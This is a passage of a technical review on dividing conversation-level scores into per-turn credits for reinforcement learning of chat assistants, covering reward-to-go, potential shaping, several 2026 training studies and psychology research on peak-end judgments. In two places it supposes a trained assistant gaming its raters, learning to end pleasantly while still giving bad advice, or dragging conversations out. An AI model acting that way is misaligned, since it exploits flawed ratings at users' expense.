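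Another objection is that a turn's credit can include luck in the user's response. Suppose the assistant asks a question and the user is equally likely to answer "red wine" or "no idea". The value is 5.5 before the question, 9 after "red wine" and 5 after "no idea", so just after the question it is 7, the average of 9 and 5. If we measure the change after the user responds, the question's credit is 3.5 or −0.5, even though the assistant wrote the same thing both times. If we measure it before the user responds, the credit is always 1.5, and the remaining +2 or −2 comes from the user's response.

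The luck averages out to zero over many conversations, so it doesn't bias training, but it does add noise. It matters more when someone is reading a single transcript. The solution is to give the user's messages their own credits:

score = starting value + credits for replies + credits for user messages

Each assistant reply's credit is then its advantage. These credits no longer account for the whole score, but the assistant was responsible for only part of it.

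The methods above treat this luck differently. RUDDER's formula compares the expected score just after one reply with the expected score just after the next, so the next reply gets the credit for whatever the user says in between. After the user says "no idea", even an average reply would get a credit of −2.

TRACE credits a search with the effect of its result. In one failed attempt, an agent had to count how many of three women shared a surname. It searched an incomplete page for the name, found no match and wrongly concluded that none of them had it. The method measures the gap as soon as the result arrives, so the credit of −4.05 penalizes a reasonable search rather than the wrong conclusion. *TRACE* nevertheless presents this credit as locating the bad inference.

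Log ratios are computed only from the assistant's messages. If users are unpredictable, the best policy's log ratios match the credits we get by measuring expected score before the user responds, so they don't add up to the score minus a constant. Applying DPO to whole conversations without allowing for this credits the assistant with some of the score changes caused by chance variation in the user's replies. A separate value model could estimate how the user's messages change the expected score, but then the policy's probabilities alone would no longer determine the credits.

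## Training comparisons: does the choice change what a model learns?

Suppose we train two copies of a model on the same conversation scores but divide the scores differently among the turns. Whether the copies should differ in theory depends on how the update uses the turn credits. If it uses reward-to-go, the average update is the same however the scores are divided, so the copies should differ only because of noise and errors in value estimates. If it uses each turn's credit directly as that reply's advantage, we should expect different models.

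Four studies from 2026 made such comparisons. They trained agents that use tools, agents that must agree on a plan with a partner, assistants that tutor, write and give medical advice, and assistants that offer emotional support.

### Crediting every step or only the last one

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to handle a shop's customer-service requests. To exchange an item, for example, the agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, then write the exchange to a database. A program scores the result by how many of the required database changes are correct.

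For each of five random seeds, they collected one batch of transcripts from the language model Qwen3-14B and trained several versions of the model on that batch, with a single update each. GRPO first turns a transcript's score into one advantage, A, for the whole transcript. The versions then differ in how they use A:

- Every turn gets A.
- The turns share A in proportion to the database progress each one made.
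- The turns get the same shares as in the progress version, but in random positions.

These credits act directly as advantages. The database usually changes only when the agent writes the final result, so in 98% of transcripts a single turn made all the progress. In a six-turn transcript with A = 1, the first version gives credits of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the second gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). With the second version, the agent learns nothing about looking up the order, although it needs the order number to write the exchange.

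When the whole reward comes at the end, reward-to-go gives every turn the same credit, because at every turn all of the reward is still to come. Equal credit can therefore arise without splitting the score equally among the turns. So Zhou and colleagues are comparing ordinary reward-to-go with the use of turn rewards as advantages, and theory predicts a difference.

They found one. Their main measure, support, is the share of database entries needing a change that ended up with the correct value:

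| Credit | Average support |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.522 |
| Full advantage for every turn | 0.563 |
| Advantage divided among progress turns | 0.510 |
| Same shares on random turns | 0.513 |

On all five seeds, crediting progress turns gave lower support than crediting every turn. The model also completed fewer tasks, 34% compared with 40%. Crediting random turns did about as well as crediting progress turns, although it was tested on only four seeds. The choice of score mattered even more than how credit was divided. Replacing the partial score with pass or fail reduced support to 0.484.

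The tests are noisy. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained models, the models' support changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. To reduce the noise, they tested competing versions in the same batch, which removes only the noise that the versions share.

The versions also differ in total credit, which in the six-turn example is 6 for the first version and 1 for the others. A cap on the size of each update was active throughout, so no version made a larger update. But dividing a fixed total among the turns changes how much each transcript counts, because each turn in a longer transcript gets less credit.

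### Equalizing the total

A later experiment gave every version the same total credit. Zhou and colleagues used ToolACE-2-8B, a model specialized for calling software tools, with 20 seeds. The tasks came from BFCL V3, a benchmark whose checker examines the state of the software after every turn. The table compares each version's success rate with that of an even spread:

| Turns that share the credit | Difference from an even spread |
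|---|---|
| One turn, with the most visible progress | −0.048 |
| About three turns, chosen by visible progress | −0.017 |
| About three random turns | −0.003 |
| All tool calls, usually five or six | +0.010 |

Putting all the credit on one turn did worse than spreading it evenly on 18 of the 20 seeds, so concentrating credit can be harmful even when the total is the same. Crediting three progress turns also seemed to do worse than the even spread, but this result is less certain. Crediting three random turns did about as well as the even spread.

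Giving every turn the full advantage did 0.033 better than spreading it evenly and 0.050 better than crediting the three progress turns. Two-thirds of the 0.050 gap disappeared when the total credit was equal, so for this model, much of the apparent effect of spreading credit came from the amount of credit.

Zhou and colleagues attribute their results to coverage. A successful exchange requires five to eight steps, and they argue that crediting a single turn rewards only one of them, whichever turn is chosen. This explanation is convincing for progress-based credit, which almost always goes to the final write and never to the lookups. More transcripts would not help, because the lookups would still get no credit.

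The argument is weaker when the credit goes to a random turn. If each of six turns is equally likely to receive A, the average credit for each is A/6, the same as in an even spread. Random placement makes the update noisier, but all six still get credit over many transcripts. The first experiment used only 48 transcripts per update, so noise could have hurt training considerably. This effect should shrink with more data.

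Dividing credit differently also has little effect if the model rarely succeeds. Experiments with Qwen3-4B found no difference between the ways of assigning credit. The model completed the necessary steps in only 24% of its customer-service transcripts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

### When concentrated credit works better

Zhou and colleagues built an artificial task with twelve turns to find out when concentrating credit helps. A small neural network chooses one of several actions at each turn, and only some of the turns affect the score. Concentrating the credit on three turns works better than spreading it evenly only when three or fewer turns matter. Beyond three, the advantage of spreading it evenly grows as more turns matter.

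They then made the necessary turns into a chain, in which a turn counts only if all the earlier necessary turns were correct, and varied how many of these turns the checker could judge separately. The concentrated version used those judgments to assign credit. As the visible share of the chain rose from none to all of it, in four steps, the concentrated version's score minus that of the even spread was

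−0.43, −0.36, −0.27, −0.11, +0.36

The two versions would perform equally well if the checker could judge about 81% of the chain. For chains of four to ten turns, this break-even share ranged from 75% to 91%. The visible share is only about 12% to 20% in the customer-service tasks and 40% in BFCL V3.

But when the checker judges every necessary turn, the versions no longer use the same information. The concentrated version uses a correctness label for each of those turns, while the even spread uses only the final score. The concentrated version's advantage therefore comes from the extra labels as well as from where it puts the credit. Zhou and colleagues accept that targeting works here because the checker supplies the missing information.

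The 81% break-even point also has not been confirmed in a real language model. Even when Qwen3-8B's training used correct labels for the lookups, concentrating credit did no better than spreading it evenly. The artificial task shows why crediting only the final step can fail, but 81% is not a reliable threshold for deciding how to train an assistant.

### Using the progress that remains

Reward-to-go should remove the problem of uncredited lookups, because it gives earlier turns credit for later progress. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of it on Qwen3-8B with BFCL V3, again keeping the total credit equal. Each turn's share was proportional to the progress made from that turn onward. If all the progress comes on the last of four turns, all four get equal shares. If half comes on the second turn and half on the fourth, the shares are ⅓, ⅓, ⅙ and ⅙.

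With reward-to-go, the success rate was 0.025 higher than with an even spread (95% interval −0.019 to +0.069). The deficit did not appear, as theory would lead us to expect. This is weak evidence because the experiment had only five seeds, and the interval doesn't rule out a deficit of 0.018, the size of the deficit from crediting a single turn in the same experiment.

The method also differs slightly from the theorem's reward-to-go. It multiplies the whole transcript's advantage by shares of the remaining progress instead of summing the remaining rewards, so its average update may not be exactly the same.

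### Rewarding a plan before the conversation ends

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the theorem, because it uses a potential to move reward between turns. In one of its scenarios, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client presentation. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but he doesn't know which is true when the conversation starts.

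Afterwards, each participant separately records the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks whether the records match and the plan satisfies both people's private conditions. A language model checks whether the conversation supports the plan. Passing the first check earns 0.8 and passing the second earns 0.2. A conversation that passes both checks is a verified success.

Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend, and no plan is right in both. The training method, PaCPO (paired-credit policy optimization), runs a conversation in each version. After each of the agent's turns, the program prompts the agent for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The program checks this tentative plan against both versions but does not add it to the conversation.

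The potential after a turn is

Φ = 0.25 × F + 0.10 × (F − G)

where F is 1 if the agent's tentative plan fits its own version of the scenario, and G is 1 if the plan from the other conversation fits it too. Otherwise they are 0. The second term counts only once the agent could know the fact that differs between the versions. If Leo's plan fits and the plan from the other conversation does not, the potential is 0.35. If he makes the same plan in both conversations and it happens to fit, the potential is 0.25.

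PaCPO then applies ordinary potential-based shaping. Suppose an agent has two speaking turns and then records its plan, with potentials of 0.25 and 0.35 after the speaking turns and a final reward of 1. The rewards change from (0, 0, 1) to

(0.25, 0.35 − 0.25, 1 − 0.35) = (0.25, 0.10, 0.65)

The total is still 1, even if the potential depends on the other conversation, because the potentials at the start and end are zero. The potential can't depend on the agent's next reply, so subtracting it from the reward-to-go leaves the average update unchanged.

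In practice, Kang and colleagues train with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and they use a learned value model. The discount factor is 1, so discounting doesn't favour early rewards. But λ, which controls how much training relies on the value estimates, is 0.95 instead of 1, and it applies to every token. The direct weight of a reward that comes 100 tokens later is only

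0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

so the value estimates have to carry nearly all the information about it. When the estimates are poor, a reward at the end of the current turn can teach the agent something that it might not learn from a reward at the end of the conversation. The method also rescales advantages within each batch of 16 conversations, so moving reward can change the size of the updates.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations and tested each version on 240 tasks:

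| Training | Verified success | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 49 |
| PPO, reward at the end | 25.0% | 60 |
| PPO, reward moved by the potential | 28.3% | 68 |
| Same method, credit positions shuffled | 26.25% | 63 |

Training with the moved reward led to eight more solved tasks than training with the reward left at the end, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 4 points. Each method also had only one training run. When both participants used the trained model, scores averaged 28.3% with the potential and 27.2% without it over three repeats of the test, and each method's results varied by about 2 points between repeats.

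The differences on two other kinds of conversation were in the same direction but very small. Moving the reward produced three more agreements in 86 negotiations and one more successful recommendation in 154 conversations. There may be a small benefit, but these results don't establish it.

The shuffled version had five fewer successes than the full method. Kang and colleagues say that shuffling keeps the credit values but changes their positions. They don't state whether it keeps each conversation's total, although any rearrangement within a conversation would.

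Shuffling rewards between turns can change the expected update even when the totals stay the same. Suppose a good second reply makes the tentative plan correct and earns 0.25, but shuffling moves that credit to the first turn. The second reply's reward-to-go then falls by 0.25 because the reply was good. The first turn's reward now depends on what happened later, so subtracting it from the total is no longer like subtracting a baseline, which would leave the expected update unchanged. If shuffling gave worse results, that would therefore not show that two valid decompositions lead to different policies.

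### Learning how to split the score

Wang and colleagues use a learned division of credit in ITPO (implicit turn-wise policy optimization). A separate reward model starts as a copy of the assistant. A reply's implicit reward is the log-ratio reward from the previous section, with the reward model in place of the trained policy. Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of its rewards, converted to a number between 0 and 1, predicts the conversation score.

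The rewards could also apply to single tokens, but token rewards fluctuate during training. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of turns settled much sooner than the ranking of tokens, so ITPO adds up the token rewards within each reply.

The sizes of the turn rewards still change during training, even for the same transcripts. A second version, Norm-ITPO, therefore uses the implicit rewards only to calculate shares of the actual score. If zₖ is the implicit reward for turn k and S is the conversation score, the turn's credit is

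S × exp(zₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/η)

where the sum runs over all the assistant's turns. This formula for turning numbers into shares is called softmax, and η is its temperature. Suppose the three replies in the coat conversation have implicit rewards of 1, −1 and 0. The score of 6 is then divided as follows:

| Temperature | Opening question | Hot-water advice | Final correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
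| 1 | 3.99 | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

A very low temperature gives the whole conversation score to the turn with the highest implicit reward, and a very high one gives every turn an equal share. The scores don't determine the temperature, so a developer has to choose it. When the conversation score is positive, every share is positive, so the hot-water advice can't get negative credit at any temperature.

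Wang and colleagues combined these credits with several algorithms. The simplest comparison uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which generates several conversations from the same prompt. Each turn's advantage is its credit minus the average credit for the same-numbered turn in the other conversations. This comparison uses no reward-to-go, so changing the split changes what the assistant learns even on average.

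If a two-turn conversation and a five-turn conversation both score 1, and each score is split equally among the turns, each turn gets 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The shorter conversation's opening reply therefore gets more credit for the same score. Reward-to-go would give both opening replies a reward of 1.

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, talking to users simulated by a larger model. With RLOO, the results were:

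| Credit | Tutoring accuracy | Writing, BLEU | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score for every turn | 29.06 | 37.35 | 65.12 |
| Random split, equal on average | 30.00 | 37.81 | 63.15 |
| Split by a judge model | 28.87 | 42.34 | 66.77 |
| Learned turn rewards (ITPO) | 29.06 | 44.59 | 68.43 |
| Learned softmax split (Norm-ITPO) | 32.50 | 44.83 | 69.24 |

The random split uses a method that Wang and colleagues call uniform decomposition. It draws new shares at random, so a two-turn conversation might have shares of 0.1 and 0.9, and the shares are equal only on average. Random shares worked about as well as giving every turn the full score, but this result doesn't show how an exactly equal split would perform.

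The learned softmax split did best on all three tasks. Its lead over the full score was largest in writing, where learned splits also did better with the study's two other algorithms. Smaller differences are less reliable because the results have no error ranges and some rankings changed with the algorithm. In the medical task, for example, the judge's split beat the full score by 1.7 points with RLOO but trailed it by 3.3 points with GRPO.

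### Whether the learned split found the important turns

Wang and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with human opinions. Three experts identified the best and worst assistant turns in 32 conversations and settled their disagreements, which gave 64 choices. Norm-ITPO matched 48 and ITPO matched 47, while random choices would match 16 on average. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much more capable model that read the same conversations, matched 58.

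This is good evidence that the reward model learned something about which replies people consider good from whole-conversation scores alone. However, the experts judged the quality of the replies, not how much each one changed the final score. They also chose only the best and worst turns. Credits of (5, −1, 2) and (3, 1, 2) have the same best and worst turns, but the middle reply did harm only under the first set.

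The rankings of turns also stabilized early in training, and ITPO and Norm-ITPO ended with similar rankings. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the preference among turns is intrinsic. But both reward models started from the same language model, used the same kind of reward and learned from conversation scores in the same way, so we would expect them to rank turns similarly even if many other splits fit the scores equally well.

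Stable rewards can still depend on arbitrary choices. In the running example, gradient descent gave the same rewards every time it started from zero, but a different starting point gave different rewards that fit equally well. To test whether the learned split depends on such choices, Wang and colleagues would have to vary the starting model, the reference model or the form of the reward, and compare splits that predict the scores equally well.

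### How the credits enter the update

The same paper allows a rough check of the theory, because Wang and colleagues also trained the assistant using PPO with a value model. This takes later rewards into account, so the way the score is divided should matter less than with RLOO. The table shows the gain from the learned softmax split over the undivided score:

| Algorithm | Tutoring | Writing | Medical |
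|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, credits used directly | +3.4 | +7.5 | +4.1 |
| PPO, with later rewards and a value model | +0.3 | +4.6 | +4.0 |

The gain was smaller with PPO in tutoring and writing, as theory suggests, but about the same in the medical task. Poor value estimates could explain the gains that remained, since Wang and colleagues found that the value model learned slowly. The softmax split also breaks a condition of the theorem because an early turn's reward depends on what happens afterwards. A later reply with a high implicit reward reduces the shares of all earlier turns. The split could therefore change the average update even with perfect value estimates, as with PaCPO's shuffled credits.

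Using turn rewards directly can also beat using the total, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, found with conversations about emotional support. A judge model estimates a simulated user's remaining emotional needs after every reply, and the turn reward is the reduction in those needs. The rewards add up to the total reduction over the conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average results over three seeds on a test of emotional support were:

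| How training used the turn rewards | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 15.7 |
| Total for every turn, with GRPO | 28.2 |
| Total for every turn, with REINFORCE++ | 31.7 |
| Each turn's own reward, with REINFORCE++ | 50.3 |
| Half own reward, half reward-to-go (MICA) | 58.2 |

REINFORCE++ is an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares results across a larger batch of conversations. Training it on each turn's own reward instead of the total raised the score by 18.6 points. A turn's own reward ignores the reply's later effects, but it also removes the noise from the rest of the conversation. For this model, reducing the noise seems to have mattered more than losing that information. On three newer models, the same change raised the score by only about 3 to 6 points, and MICA again did best.

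These results are compatible with those from the customer-service tasks. A database check usually gives credit to only one turn, so using turn credits directly leaves the lookups with none. The emotional-support judge rates every turn, so every reply has its own signal. Adding reward-to-go helps with replies whose benefits appear later.

None of these experiments changes only the division of credit, because most of the methods also use information that the conversation score doesn't contain:

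| Method | How turn credits enter | Information beyond the score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for progress turns | Directly as advantages | Database or software changes after each turn |
| PaCPO | As rewards, with a value model | Tentative plans, checks against both versions, and a model's record of when facts came out |
| Judge's split, with RLOO | Directly as advantages | The judge's opinion of each turn |
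| ITPO and Norm-ITPO, with RLOO | Directly as advantages | No turn labels, but a second model's existing knowledge of language |
| MICA | Half directly, half as reward-to-go | A judge's estimate of the user's needs after each reply |

The extra information may help even if a method divides the score among the turns incorrectly. To test part of this, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing any method that targets particular turns with a shuffled control, which credits the same number of turns at random. If the two perform equally well, the benefit probably doesn't come from choosing the right turns. If the shuffled version does worse, we still can't conclude that the original credits were correct, because shuffling also adds noise and, with reward-to-go, can bias the update.

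## Is a conversation score a sum of turn rewards at all?

Calling a turn's credit correct or incorrect assumes that there is a true credit to compare it with. There are two opposing views on whether a true credit exists.

On one view, users react to each reply as they read it, and their rating is the sum of those reactions. The turn rewards then exist before anyone asks for a score, so a method that roughly recovers them is approximating something real. Lee and colleagues relied on something like this when they used a sum of turn rewards to approximate how people felt about a half-hour conversation. The view fits ordinary experience. The hot-water advice annoys the user when they read it, and we would expect that annoyance to lower the rating whatever else happens.

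On the other view, a score is a judgment of the whole conversation. A user thinks about whether the coat is clean, perhaps remembers an irritating moment, and settles on 6. The user didn't add up scores for each turn, so asking how many of the 6 points belong to the opening question is like asking how many of a film's four stars belong to its second scene. Turn rewards may still speed up training, but (5, −1, 2) is no more correct than (2, 2, 2). The best support for this view comes from replies whose worth depends on other replies, such as a clarifying question, which is pointless if the assistant ignores the answer.

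Users may also react to every turn without adding the reactions up. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* asserts that a few key turns determine satisfaction. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating assistants, scores each turn and by default uses the lowest of these scores, rather than their sum, as the score for the dialogue.

### Scores that no simple sum can reproduce

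Suppose an assistant replies twice, and each reply is worth 8 if it is good and 2 if it is poor. One rater uses the lower of the two numbers as the conversation score. Another averages the worst turn and the last turn. A third considers only whether an early question helps later. For this rater, a good first reply asks for a missing fact, a good last reply uses everything the user has said, and the score is 8 if both happen and 4 otherwise.

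| How the rater forms the score | Both good | Only first good | Only last good | Both poor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst turn | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Average of worst and last turn | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Question pays off | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column applies the earlier interaction test, which subtracts the second and third scores from the first and adds the fourth. None of the results is zero, so no Markov sum fits any of the three raters. In every row, improving the first reply raises the score when the last reply is good but doesn't change it when the last reply is poor. Stretching the rating scale can't remove this contrast, so changing the scale wouldn't make a Markov sum fit.

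A sum still fits all three raters if a turn's reward can depend on earlier turns. For the first rater, the opening turn's reward can be its quality, and each later turn's reward can be the change in the lowest quality so far. The rewards are then 8 and −6 for a good reply followed by a poor one, and 2 and 0 for the reverse order, so both conversations score 2.

A sum of turn rewards can fit any set of conversation scores, even random ones, if each reward can depend on the earlier dialogue. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the raters added anything. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model that reads the dialogue so far, so even a perfect match with the survey scores wouldn't have shown that people add up their reactions.

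Someone who believes the score is a sum of turn rewards can respond to a failed test by adding more to the description of the state, such as the lowest quality so far. But the rewards then become harder to interpret as the user's reactions to each reply. For the first rater, a good reply after a poor one gets a reward of 0, even if the user was pleased with it.

### How people judge a series of moments

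Psychologists have tested whether people add up unpleasant moments. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

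Anyone minimizing total discomfort would choose the shorter trial, but 22 of the 32 students chose the longer one. In a replication, 24 of 37 people also did. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 preferred the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last, and its length matters little. In an earlier experiment they describe, people read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds five more minutes of discomfort. Under the rule, the final 4 lowers the overall discomfort from 8 to 6, but adding a 4 after a single 2 would raise it from 2 to 4. A period of mild discomfort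 therefore has no fixed value that we could add.

Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. The students felt discomfort at every moment and reported it as it happened, but their later judgment didn't add it up. So there can be facts about how good each turn was even when the final rating is not their sum. An assistant trained on such ratings might learn to end pleasantly instead of avoiding the bad advice in the middle.

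Later research supports the peak-end rule, but it also supports a competing one, that people judge an experience by the average of all its moments. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and overall judgments. The plain average did about as well. In *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), 40 students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with both pleasant and violent scenes. Average ratings over the whole film predicted the students' overall judgments better than the peak and the end did. Strijbosch and colleagues note that peak, end and average are often highly correlated, which makes it hard to tell the rules apart.

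It is unclear which rule would apply to chat. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the peak-end rule works best soon after the experience and when emotions are strong. When people judged whole days, the time-weighted average best predicted their ratings, and endings hardly mattered. Users usually rate a chat immediately, which favours the peak-end rule, but most chats are emotionally mild, which favours the average.

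If all conversations have the same length, an average is a sum divided by a constant, so evidence for averaging supports the additive view. It doesn't when lengths differ, because the same turn can raise one conversation's average and lower another's. Adding a turn worth 4 to a single turn worth 8 lowers the average to 6, while adding it to a single turn worth 2 raises the average to 3. Alaybek and colleagues found that the duration of an experience had essentially no effect on judgments of it, which is hard to reconcile with a plain sum over conversations of different lengths.

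### Turn ratings and whole ratings in dialogue

The best dialogue evidence for adding up turn rewards comes from *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022). Users searched for information by chatting with an agent, then rated each turn and the whole conversation. A weighted average of a user's own turn ratings correctly predicted, about 88% of the time, which of two conversations that user had rated higher.

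But the users had to rate all the turns first, and the researchers suspect that this led them to base the overall rating on the turn ratings. Turn ratings from outsiders gave an accuracy of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders who discussed the conversations and rated them as wholes reached 69%, so judging turn by turn seems to lose little.

Two other studies give weaker support. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) reports that the average of annotators' turn ratings matched outsiders' ratings of whole dialogues reasonably well, but did not match the users' own ratings. The paper points out that outsiders could reread the dialogue, while users may have forgotten parts of it. Annotators may also have misjudged how users reacted to each turn.

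That study also found that later turns had more influence on the overall rating. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) found the same, but the search study found that early turns had more influence. A conversation score can still be a sum of turn rewards when turns have unequal weights, since a reward may depend on a turn's position. But the disagreement suggests that no single set of weights suits every kind of conversation.

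None of this tests additivity directly, because a sum can predict scores well even when the rater doesn't add up turn rewards. For example, the rater who scores each conversation by its worst turn gives the four conversations 8, 2, 2 and 2. The best-fitting Markov sum predicts 6.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5, which explains two-thirds of the variance in the scores if the four conversations are equally common.

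### Judging by reward or by regret

Even people who judge turn by turn may not be judging turn rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two explanations of how people choose between short segments of behaviour. On the usual explanation, people prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. On the alternative, they prefer the one with less regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When each action has a predictable result,

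regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from that point on.

Participants watched a delivery van move around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each ordinary move usually cost $1 or $2. If the van gets closer to the destination in one segment and further away in another, and both segments cost $2, their sums are equal but the first has less regret.

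After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each explanation on how well it predicted preferences they had not used to fit it, where lower is better. Regret scored 0.57, which corresponds roughly to giving the preferred segment a 57% chance. Summed reward scored 0.62 (roughly 54%) and a coin toss 0.69 (50%). Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position.

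Regret predicted better, though neither explanation was very accurate. The setting also helped, because participants had learned the rewards and could see the map. But a person reading a transcript often doesn't know what the best possible reply was.

The result is not evidence against adding up turn rewards, because a segment's regret is itself a sum of each action's shortfall. The two explanations give different preferences only for fragments of conversations. For whole conversations that start from the same prompt, with a predictable user, they give identical preferences because V(start) is the same for both conversations and V(end) is zero.

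In the running example, a rater who scores replies by regret would in effect give asking 0, guessing −3, a good answer 0 and a poor answer −6. These are the advantages under the best policy, and they are the same for every choice of a and g. If asking earned −2 and guessing earned 6, a rater who scored by reward would prefer the guess, but one who scored by regret would still prefer the question. Ratings by regret therefore don't show how many points each reply contributed.

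Knox and colleagues also prove that preferences based on summed reward can fail to identify the best policy. This can happen when raters never make mistakes, because their preferences then reveal only the order of outcomes. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or win some amount. The outcomes have the same order whether the win is 9 or 11, but the gamble is better on average than a guaranteed 0 only if the win is 11.

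A different failure occurs when episodes can vary in length. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any preference between segments of equal length, but it can reverse the goal. A van should hurry to its destination if it loses a dollar per move, but never arrive if it gains a dollar per move. Comparisons of three-reply excerpts would not show whether an extra turn is worth plus or minus one point to the user, so an assistant trained on them could learn to drag conversations out. The earlier result of Skalse and colleagues, that fragment comparisons determine every reward, avoids this problem because their fragments can differ in length.

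Finally, comparisons of single steps don't reveal the discount factor. Regret-based preferences avoid all three failures and, with unlimited comparisons, identify the set of best policies. They still don't identify the turn rewards, because shaping changes those rewards without changing any regret.

### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct experiment would vary two replies independently. Researchers would write two versions of an early reply and two of a late one, combine them into four conversations, and show each conversation to different raters. If the score is a Markov sum, there should be no interaction between the two replies. Using 144 raters for each version, instead of the 16 in the earlier example, would reduce the standard error from 1 point to a third of a point, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 1 point.

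The replies should be of middling quality. If two excellent replies deserve a total of 12 on a scale that stops at 10, the rater can give only 10, and will appear not to be adding turn rewards even if they are. The user's messages should also stay the same in all four versions, which is easy when the early replies differ only in politeness. If the early reply is a question whose answer matters, the user's next message has to change with it, so that answer should count as part of the first turn.

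Ordinary transcripts are a poor substitute, because each reply influences what follows. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that treating the turns of one conversation as independent observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The experiment would therefore need many conversations as well as many raters.

An interaction between turns would rule out a simple sum, but users might still add up reactions that depend on earlier turns. Researchers could test this by stopping the same conversation at different points. Suppose two replies, each worth 8, solve the user's problem, and a third, worth 4, adds a mildly welcome tip. One group rates the conversation after the second reply, and another rates it after the third. A separate group reads the whole conversation and says only whether the tip made it better or worse.

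If raters add up their reactions to the turns and the tip pleased them, the rating should rise. If they average all the turns, it should fall from 8 to about 6.7, and if they average only the worst and last turns, it should fall to 4. If the rating falls although raters liked the tip, that would count against adding even when reactions depend on the history, because the experiment measures the reaction to the tip separately. Stopping only after the problem is solved makes the earlier rating less likely to be a forecast. Using different people at each stop prevents them from adjusting their later ratings to match their earlier ones.

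Researchers could also fit turn rewards to the scores of some combinations of replies and use them to predict the scores of others. In the running example, the scores of 10, 4 and 7 predict a score of 4 + 7 − 10 = 1 for guessing and answering badly, which matches the actual score. For the rater who scores a conversation by its worst turn, the scores of 8, 2 and 2 predict 2 + 2 − 8 = −4 for two poor replies, but the actual score is 2. If rewards can depend on the history in any way, the other three scores don't constrain the missing one.

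The researchers would have to hold out whole combinations, since a random sample of transcripts would mostly repeat combinations already used to fit the model. They should also compare the sum with the worst-turn, average and peak-end rules, using the same turn ratings for each. A second set of ratings of the same conversations would show how much of the remaining error comes from disagreement among raters.
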